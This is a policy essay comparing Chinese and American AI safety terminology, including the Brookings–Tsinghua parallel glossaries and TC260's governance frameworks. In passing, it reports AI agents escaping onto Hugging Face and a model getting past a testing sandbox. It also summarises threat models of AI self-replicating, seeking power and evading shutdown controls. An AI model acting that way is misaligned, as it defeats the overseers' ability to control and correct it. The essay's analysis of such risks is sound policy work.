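# Shared AI Safety Vocabulary in Chinese and American Policy

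## The two policy vocabularies and what a shared term must do

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the Chinese and American governments agreed on a forum for talks about artificial intelligence. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the name as "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

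President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Most differences between the two official vocabularies are harder to spot. Both governments say in public that advanced AI carries risks. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" (AsiaOne, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026), and in September both sides promised to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits." But officials in each country take their words from their own institutions, laws and political habits. The same word can mean an engineering problem in one capital and a threat to the state or a trade grievance in the other. A shared term must convey a safety concern to both governments without implying that one of them is ahead, should stop, or should write the rules.

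### Who writes the official words

Foreigners encounter Chinese official language on AI mostly through three bodies. One is the foreign ministry, which addresses other governments in lofty language. In May 2026, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that China and the United States would hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said that "two leading AI powers" should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the sake of "human civilization", but the published statement mentions no hazards.

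The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked Chinese bodies that work on AI safety, points out that the CAC is also the country's main online censorship office. Companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public, so its vocabulary affects them.

TC260, a cybersecurity committee of the national standards body, works under the CAC's guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework lists AI risks and countermeasures for each. TC260 issued Framework 1.0 in September 2024 and Framework 2.0 a year later. The newest edition is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

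On the American side, the White House sets the tone and has lately been choosing the terms as well. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US would write "super intelligence" in all government documents, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The Treasury has a less obvious part in shaping the vocabulary, because the two governments took up AI inside their economic and trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows, and because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the September agreement before the summit. Bessent's language is much narrower than Guo's. Before the talks began, Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of the models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together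 to Promote AI Governance*.

The Commerce Department houses the technical agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress writes the statutes and does not have to use the president's terms.

### How binding each kind of text is

A phrase carries different weight in a statute than in a meeting summary, but people who compare Chinese and American policy language often quote statutes against meeting summaries.

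Law is the most binding form of policy. A 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the article sets no detailed duties for companies, and that the comprehensive AI law on Chinese legislators' work plan has no official draft yet. The State Council, China's cabinet, put faster work on AI legislation on its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In the US, a federal statute must pass Congress, while an executive order mainly directs federal agencies and the next president can revoke it.

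Standards rank lower but can decide whether a product reaches the market. A developer must file a model with the CAC before launch and meet its standards, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated one national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. But its translators doubted that the more stringent measures were enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

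Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare Framework 2.0 with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because neither is binding, but they expect the Chinese framework to become rules much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation. TC260 drafted a map of the standards needed to carry out Framework 1.0 within four months of publishing it, and ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the CAC as holding back from new binding rules while keeping its influence through these yearly editions. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a Chinese news interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but that a regulator can use it as a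 yardstick for judging a company. Americans who dismiss the framework as "only voluntary" are therefore probably misjudging it.

Initiatives and action plans address other governments and are not binding. Examples include China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 26, 2025 (the Action Plan) and the "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which Beijing presented at the UN that September and which Sheehan and Singer call relatively vague. A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting with another government. Each side writes its own, and as a result one forum got two names.

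Terms can drop out as Chinese policy language moves into more authoritative documents. In February 2024, TC260 published technical guidance for testing generative AI that encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that the committee dropped this passage when it turned the guidance into a draft national standard, a more authoritative kind of text. So a Chinese phrase about extreme risk may be sincere and still have no force. In Washington, by contrast, a phrase can spread to every agency because the president prefers it, without any law behind it.

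### Four Chinese words

Four words come up constantly in the Chinese texts.

- *Anquan* (安全), literally something like "calm and whole", covers both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection from hostile acts, including threats to the state); on the cover of Framework 3.0 the same two characters become "safety" in the title and the "security" of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.
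- *Kekong* (可控), "able to control", usually follows *anquan* in the stock phrase *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable", which leaves open who does the controlling.
- *Shikong* (失控), "lose control", is the everyday word for a car in a skid, and in AI policy means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system.
- *Hongxian* (红线), "red line", is a limit that nobody may cross, and Chinese speakers use it freely for domestic prohibitions, as when Wen's interviewer remarked that Framework 3.0 had drawn red lines around the downloading and use of open-source models.

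A literal translation may not settle what a term means. *Shikong* and "loss of control" appear to match exactly, but Chinese and American experts spent part of a November 2025 meeting in Dubai on concepts and terminology around that phrase, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Tsinghua CISS is a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The meeting was part of a Track 2 dialogue, a series of regular talks between experts who do not speak for their governments.

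### How a safety phrase signals advantage

Even a well-translated phrase can fail because of what the other side hears in it about power.

Sometimes one side hears a ranking in the other's wording. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from the American half of that same Track 2 dialogue, urges both governments to reduce military risks together. It also notes that both countries lead the world "even as the United States maintains a notable lead over China". An American reader will hardly notice the aside, but a Chinese official may well take it as the premise of the invitation, in which the leader proposes terms to the follower. Guo's "two leading AI powers" and Bessent's "two AI superpowers" avoid this by ranking both countries together, above all others.

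A phrase can also amount to a request that one side stop. "Pause" and "slow down" can have this effect, even though they sound even-handed, because a halt freezes the countries' current ranking. The country behind gives up its chance to catch up, while the country ahead fears giving up its lead if it doubts that the other will comply. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* reported that both leaders rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow development. The interview with Wen suggests how such calls sound in China. The interviewer mentioned American executives who wanted a slowdown and, in the same sentence, the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger US national security.

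A list of hazards can also include a request that another country stop doing something. TC260's list of supply-chain risks to AI includes countries using technological monopoly and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. It doesn't name the United States, but the reference is clear. An American negotiator who accepted that list as a shared account of AI safety would be conceding that US export controls are a safety hazard.

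Framework 3.0 and the Brookings commentary both call for cooperation, but each assumes that its own side will draft the rules and others will revise them. Framework 3.0 calls for the early creation of a global governance framework with broad consensus, and for the World AI Cooperation Organization to play a full role as an "authoritative" platform. The Brookings commentary advises Washington to work with allies to broaden support for "its vision" and establish shared principles.

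Domestic audiences complicate the use of shared terms. An official who addresses a rival government is also speaking to people at home, and often cares more about them. TC260 published Framework 2.0 with an official English translation, which suggests it expected foreign readers, but released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the document is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers.

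Institutions' names also have to suit audiences both at home and abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a group of well-connected Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the US and British AI safety institutes in early 2025. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", which suits a leadership that puts growth first. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" altogether when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Berkowitz notes that Trump has also said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, so a US official who brings home a shared term has to defend it to people who have heard that message.

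### Four questions for a candidate term

A term meant for both governments has to get through four questions:

1. Does it name the same hazard in both languages?
2. Can each government use it at home?
3. Does it favor one side, by ranking them, asking one to stop, or handing one the pen?
4. Can anyone check whether a government has kept a promise made in these words?

"Accident" makes a good trial, because it is about as neutral a word as either language offers. The usual Chinese equivalent is *shigu* (事故).

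The two words cover much the same hazards in ordinary cases. Both refer to harm that nobody intended, and TC260 uses *shigu* for chains of failures among groups of robots, where an English-speaking engineer would also write "accident". The words are harder to apply to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Framework 3.0 describes agents that pursue a legitimate task, form an intention to attack along the way, and break into other systems. AsiaOne reported that something similar happened in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents intruded on the model repository Hugging Face. That is presumably an accident for the developer, but it looks a lot like a break-in to the owner of the network. English speakers would disagree among themselves about such a case, so the difficulty is not one of translation.

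Officials in both countries can use the word with little political difficulty at home. Both countries already investigate factory and aircraft accidents, and neither has to adopt the other's theory of AI to investigate AI accidents too. But an official who uses the word admits that something went wrong, which may be why governments are slow to use it.

The term doesn't favor either side much. It implies no ranking, no demand to stop and no claim over the rules, and both countries have had cases. A month after the Hugging Face intrusion, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The term could favor one side again once someone attaches a duty to it. An obligation to report accidents would probably weigh more on the country with the more capable systems or the more inquisitive press.

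A promise about "accidents" is hard to check because accidents differ from attacks in intent, which a foreign government cannot inspect. Tsinghua CISS warns that states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. To make the promise checkable, the two sides would have to replace the word with things an outsider can observe, such as the system leaving its test environment, entering a network without the owner's permission, or taking the developer a certain number of hours to shut down. In September, both governments instead used "incident", which leaves out intent, when they agreed to set up a communication channel. But Berkowitz wrote that it was not clear what kind of incident would be serious enough for either side to use the channel.

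## The case for defining terms side by side

Some Chinese and American experts have worked for years on gaps like the undefined "incident" in the September agreement. They think part of the danger between the two countries comes from misunderstanding, and that people can reduce it by writing down what they mean before a crisis.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings Institution's AI talks with Chinese experts, gave the best argument for defining terms side by side at the public Brookings event *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). If each country believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail, each expects its rival to rush out military AI without proper safeguards and has a reason to do the same. So in the first rounds the two teams exchanged memos on AI's "failure modes", meaning the ways it can go wrong. By Meserole's account, the memos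 weakened that reasoning because each side could read that the other knew the hazards, and neither had to trust the other's intentions. Meserole was a participant, and the exchange involved a few dozen experts rather than two defense ministries, but the mechanism is plausible and requires few resources.

After joining the terminology group in 2023, Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua CISS, found that everybody agreed AI risks needed managing, but it was unclear which risks they meant. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI made worse. Two governments could have a friendly discussion about "AI risk" and then prepare for different things.

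Something like this may have happened in May 2024, when the two governments held the only official AI talks of the Biden years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China center, calls the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. But Hass's remedy is better diplomatic preparation, which is a larger task than defining terms.

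### How the two teams wrote their lists

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, led the dialogue from its start in October 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. They published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped them build trust. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026.

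At the 2025 event, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, pointed out that China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao saw no reason why China and the United States could not reach consensus on AI if the nuclear powers could do so on such a sensitive subject.

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS produced two parallel glossaries rather than a common text. Each team defined the terms separately and published its own list. People who describe the project often miss this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, called the result a "common glossary", and Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, reported a "shared glossary".

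The teams picked terms that matter for military and security uses of AI, and looked for definitions in their own governments' publications. In Munich in February 2024, they set the definitions of the first six terms side by side: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. Brookings explained that the teams wanted to compare what the two governments had published, not find a lowest common denominator.

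Negotiators who have to agree on one definition tend to pick words loose enough for both sides, then interpret them differently. Writing two definitions side by side keeps the disagreement visible. It also spares each team from signing the other's words, which would be harder to defend at home.

A single text can work between governments that are closer to each other. European and American experts maintain one list of AI terms, and NIST's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes how they sorted 34 outside contributions when they revised it. A translator's glossary works in only one direction. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* translates *AI duiqi* (AI对齐) as "AI alignment" without comment. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. The translation is correct, but an American can't learn from it whether a Chinese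 official who uses the phrase has the same problem in mind.

The first parallel lists, one American and one Chinese, came out in August 2024 under the same five headings. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) draws mostly on the Pentagon's dictionary, directives and strategy papers. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) uses the Chinese military's glossary, national standards, and a working paper China submitted to UN talks on weapons.

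The Chinese team noted that some American terms had no Chinese equivalent. In Pentagon usage, a "decision point" is a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest Chinese concept is the decision itself, which a commander makes after receiving an order and working out what the superior officer intends. If an American and a Chinese officer agreed to put a human at every "decision point", the agreement would settle little until they also agreed on what the term meant.

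The second batch of terms dealt with risk. On February 13-14, 2025, again in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine on the American list are catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", strategic stability and dual-use technology. Both teams added a tenth, "loss of control", on January 20, 2026.

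### Four pairs of definitions

The two definitions of *artificial intelligence* are close enough for most purposes. The American team used the Pentagon's 2018 definition, the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The Chinese team used one from a standardization white paper published the same year, which defines AI as the "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use digital computers to simulate and extend human intelligence. Both define AI by reference to human intelligence, but the Chinese definition is broader because it includes research as well as the resulting products. A Chinese negotiator could therefore hear a proposal to restrict "military AI" as a proposal to restrict research, when the American meant only what machines do once deployed. A sentence of clarification would prevent this misunderstanding.

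The term *autonomous weapon* is even easier to misunderstand. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a human supervisor can override it. The Chinese team quoted China's 2022 working paper instead of offering a single definition. That paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it acts without human intervention for the whole mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that people can't predict. The paper proposes to prohibit these weapons and regulate the rest.

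So a drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches with a stop button is an autonomous weapon to the Pentagon, but falls outside the class that China would prohibit. When Beijing calls for a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, it is offering to give up weapons that nobody can switch off, which most commanders probably wouldn't want anyway. An American who hears this may think that China has offered to give up a large part of its future arsenal. A Chinese listener, in turn, may think that a Pentagon official who talks openly about a policy for autonomous weapons is defending machines that nobody can stop.

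The Chinese term for *controllability* covers two American terms. The American team defined AI controllability in 2025 as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output. The ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves comes under a separate American term, "governability". The Chinese team's 2024 entry on controllability includes both abilities and requires that a human bear final responsibility. If a Chinese official promised that a system was "controllable", an American who had both definitions would know that the promise ought to include the ability to deactivate it. Otherwise, the American might ask for "governability" as well, and the official might not understand the request.

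The most useful pair of definitions is probably the one for *loss of control*. The American team defined it as a context in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system is misaligned or can deceive people or replicate itself. Li Qiang, the scholar of military law who wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and had to write one. Li's definition covers cases where people can't effectively oversee the system and intervene, which matches the American definition, but it also covers cases where the system fails to operate as they intended.

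That "or" makes the Chinese definition much wider. Read literally, it covers a delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address, even if the owner can unplug it. Li also includes a case that English speakers would call misuse, in which terrorists use a model to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. The model may be perfectly obedient there, but the state has lost control of the knowledge and, with it, of its system for containing such weapons.

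If the two governments promised to warn each other about "loss of control", American officials would expect to hear about systems that had escaped their operators. Chinese officials might also expect a warning if a terrorist group had obtained a pathogen recipe from an American model, and might take silence as a broken promise.

Li suggests borrowing from international law to settle how much control is enough. Lawyers have two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state helps organize or plan the group's military actions, as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li would apply both tests to AI by analogy, so a company that sets up an AI agent, gives it a broad goal and leaves it to work might have overall control of the agent without effective control of each thing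 it does. The American entry does not distinguish between degrees of control.

### English speakers disagree too

The glossaries could also help Americans understand each other. The American team defines an "existential risk" as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. It cites a book on American defense planning in the 1960s for this threshold. But many AI researchers use the phrase to mean human extinction, or something close to it.

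The disorder goes well beyond this phrase. LawAI's literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that confusion over how to define and rank severe AI hazards could make policymakers' work harder.

Security specialists have reached a similar view. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to find where work on AI security would matter most and where it would achieve the most for its cost. Their agenda includes "harmonized terminology", though participants didn't rate it among the ten most important areas. That seems about right, because a shared glossary won't prevent model theft, but it costs little and can help people share warnings faster.

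### What the glossaries have changed so far

None of these experts can make commitments for a government. The American team warns that its definitions are unofficial and that official policy will supersede them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* that this unofficial status is useful because governments can let outsiders explore an idea, deny any connection with it, and adopt the parts they like. He adds that serving officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions and 50-page studies.

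Some of these nongovernmental experts also have defense backgrounds. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in early 2025, is a former undersecretary of defense. The 14 members of the Chinese glossary group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a member of the glossary group, proposes that the two governments extend their principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and that Track 2 experts start defining which systems it should cover.

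There is little evidence that officials have used the glossaries. Forrest told the 2025 event that the nuclear principle, which Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is unlikely, because Brookings reported in April 2024, four months before the glossaries came out, that the experts already agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither of the 2024 lists has an entry on nuclear launch. Kahl claimed only that the experts had found that they agreed, and that the presidents later endorsed the same principle. The experts' conversations may well have made that endorsement easier, but neither Forrest nor Kahl named an official who had consulted the glossary. The American list still has no entry for "incident", the word the two governments chose in September 2026.

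A definition also cannot remove a conflict of interest. Under the Chinese entry on "transparency," people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, but transparency must not harm national interests. An American who reads this learns the limits of a Chinese promise of transparency, but the definition does not loosen them.

The participants mostly concede the point. Edelman describes the dialogue as one of mutual interest without mutual trust. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar in the glossary group, recalled at the 2025 event that states had spent a lot of time on norms for responsible behavior in cyberspace, then accused each other of violations because nobody could verify what anyone had done. Lu was more hopeful about AI safety because it is more technical and neither side wants to lose control. If Lu is right, side-by-side definitions should help most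 with accidents that both governments fear, and much less with capabilities that one of them wants to keep.

Dong helps write definitions but doubts that they can be neutral. Dong's *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?") describes the assessment of AI risk as "strategic gamesmanship". In Dong's view, the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" casts American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. This is a good argument for parallel glossaries. If defining a risk is a way to gain power, the two sides have reason to fight over a single text, while separate lists let each side write its own definitions. They can still fight over which terms to include, and 11 of the 20 terms proposed in Munich did not get paired definitions that time.

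Publishing a difference may also entrench it, because negotiators will find it harder to compromise once a national definition is in print. To guard against this, the Chinese team called its first list "interim findings", and the American team calls its own a "living document", although it has so far announced only additions. The danger is probably small for weapons terms, since both teams mostly quoted what their governments had already published.

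The risk is larger for "loss of control". Li had no official Chinese definition to quote, so the expert draft, including its reference to terrorists, could become the Chinese position because no other exists. The two teams still considered the matter open. Three weeks after they published their entries, more than 40 participants met in Munich and returned to clarifying the terminology of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

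## The case that Chinese and American risk language is converging

Li Qiang's definition of "loss of control" was new, but the hazard was already familiar in Chinese policy. Since 2024, TC260 has warned about AI systems that copy themselves and try to take control from people, which is close to what American researchers mean by "loss of control". Some researchers who compare the two countries' documents find that, as in this case, Chinese and American risk lists increasingly include the same dangers, even when diplomats make no progress.

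In September 2025, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published Framework 2.0, which warns that terrorists could use AI to build weapons and that AI could escape human control. American officials and scientists had been giving Congress the same two warnings for years. The two governments still disagreed about international governance. Nine days after the framework was published, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. At the same session, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, asked for a global consensus on governing it, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI.

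"Converging" is a claim about change, so it needs a starting point. Two studies provide one for 2024.

### Where the two sides stood in 2024

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by scientists, company leaders and politicians in both countries. They began the Chinese search with a single term, 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese phrase for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The results led them to other terms, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"), which they also searched for. They prioritized officials and their academic advisers, and looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

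Warnings about severe harm from AI have appeared in both China and the United States. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Bingxing Fang, who directs a Chinese national network security laboratory, warned in 2020 about AI systems that harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In the United States, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. Four senators proposed a plan to keep AI from helping anyone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

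This method can show that people in both countries have these worries, but not how common the worries are. A search that starts from "AGI" finds people who already talk like AGI researchers, many of whom probably read the same English-language papers. It would miss an official who treated the same hazard as an ordinary matter of *anquan*. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive, and they describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

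*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was more systematic. In April 2024 the researchers gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, ranging from regulations and standards to company white papers and technical reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance approach discussed. Then they rated how far the two countries agreed. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" that it matched in part but with key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

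China and the United States overlapped strongly on two of the eight risks tracked: unreliable AI systems, and systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on five risks, including bias, weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could threaten national security. It was weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about remedies, with weak overlap on risk assessments, disclosure of information and legal liability.

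The rating for dangerous capabilities covers a lot of variation. Both countries worried about chemical and biological weapons but classified the risk differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, tested models for information about hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American evaluators asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model that recited a well-known recipe might therefore fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. American companies also worried about AI that is too good at persuading people, a concern that barely appeared in the Chinese documents. Siddiqui and colleagues found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, and far more discussion of it in the United States.

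Their ratings are subjective judgments. Two of the researchers rated each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but used no formal statistic to measure how often they agreed.

A bigger problem is that most of the American evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and quote Vice President JD Vance's remark that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Chinese officials may have been converging with an American vocabulary that the US government was about to drop.

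The White House has kept more of its risk language than Vance's remark suggests, though the names of hazards have survived the change of president better than the word "safety". America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, still calls for testing whether frontier AI could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for research on interpretability and control.

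### What Framework 1.0 put on the list

TC260 published Framework 1.0 five months after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents. It describes official Chinese thinking about risk much more fully than any document in their set.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) opens with four principles: regulators should tolerate innovation but be careful about safety, follow the technology closely and adjust quickly, combine technical fixes with management, and cooperate with other countries. The preamble to these principles prioritizes "innovative development" and lists national sovereignty among the things to protect. Apart from the reference to sovereignty, most of this could come from an American agency.

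The framework then divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use, with 13 of each. Inherent risks include opaque reasoning, biased or poisoned training data, false outputs and hidden backdoors. TC260 sorts the risks from use by where the harm falls: in cyberspace, in the physical world, in what people believe, or in ethics and social order. So a model's tendency to produce false outputs is an inherent risk, while the danger that a false output causes a self-driving car to injure someone is a risk from use. The division helps show who should act. A developer can work on false outputs in general, while a carmaker has to decide what the car may do based on one.

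TC260 pairs the risks with countermeasures, some technical and some for governments and industry. One risk is that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The technical countermeasures are to keep sensitive data in those fields out of the training set and to get better at tracing what customers use a system for. For governance, TC260 proposes that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. Biden's order similarly required developers to notify the government about general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

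Loss of control comes last on the list. TC260 warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Most of that would be familiar to an American safety researcher. The exception is self-awareness, which American descriptions usually leave out because a system could take over computers without it.

The countermeasures for loss of control are much less developed. TC260 files it under "ethical risks", and the technical measures for that group are screening data and outputs for discrimination and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Those controls might help a power company whose own system misbehaves, but they would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. In another part of the framework, TC260 tells users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and be ready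 to switch to manual methods.

TC260's 2024 framework named the hazard but hardly addressed it. AI Safety in China nevertheless credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", which is a reasonable description when the framework is compared with earlier Chinese documents.

### What changed in Framework 2.0

A year later, TC260 revised the framework together with China's national computer emergency response center. The contributors it thanked included Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to comply with any rules that followed.

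Framework 2.0 grades risks as well as listing them. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for, and how widely. One model could therefore get a low grade in a small shop's chatbot and a much higher one in a hospital network. The revision also adds a third category, "derivative" risks, for effects on society such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. Framework 1.0 gave separate advice to developers, providers and users, while Framework 2.0 is organized by the stages of a system's life.

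Framework 2.0's passage on weapons is more specific than Framework 1.0's. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes it at length. TC260 explains that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that some systems can also look up documents while they answer, and that extremists could use both to learn how to make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern AI system inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. Framework 2.0 still proposes to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, as Framework 1.0 did.

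TC260 moved loss of control from the end of a list to the front of the document, adding a fifth governing principle on trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control. It also added an addendum of basic principles for trustworthy AI. The first is human control, which requires that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. Developers are also asked to align systems with human values. The document now includes countermeasures meant for loss of control, such as "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, though these only work if the system hasn't found a way around them.

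Chinese commentators noticed the change. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Both had reason to be generous because they were explaining an official document to Chinese readers, but they could have praised other parts of it.

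Sheehan and Singer closely read a single document and its background. They see the document as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks, and they think Beijing may be giving "real weight" to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. But they doubt that the document lays the groundwork for any particular international agreement, and they note that China still puts development ahead of risk in both words and practice.

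The table lists some risks from Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 next to the closest American terms. Most of the American terms come from the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues examined.

| Risk in the Chinese frameworks | Nearest American term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Poor robustness under attack or in changing conditions | Lack of robustness | Small, though the exact Chinese definition is unclear |
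| Abuse of AI for cyberattacks | Dangerous cyber capabilities | American documents also worry about what rival states gain |
| Loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) misuse | The Chinese list has missiles where the American one has radiological weapons |
| AI competing with humanity for control | Loss of control, autonomy and self-replication | The Chinese text adds self-awareness |
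| Cognitive warfare | Persuasion | The Chinese concern is sovereignty and public values, the American one is what a model can do to its audience |
| Information and content safety | No close equivalent | The Chinese entry includes "ideological security" |

The first four rows support the convergence case well. An American and a Chinese expert could go through them together and spend most of their time on details. The last two rows concern who may influence what the public believes, where the goals of the two political systems differ.

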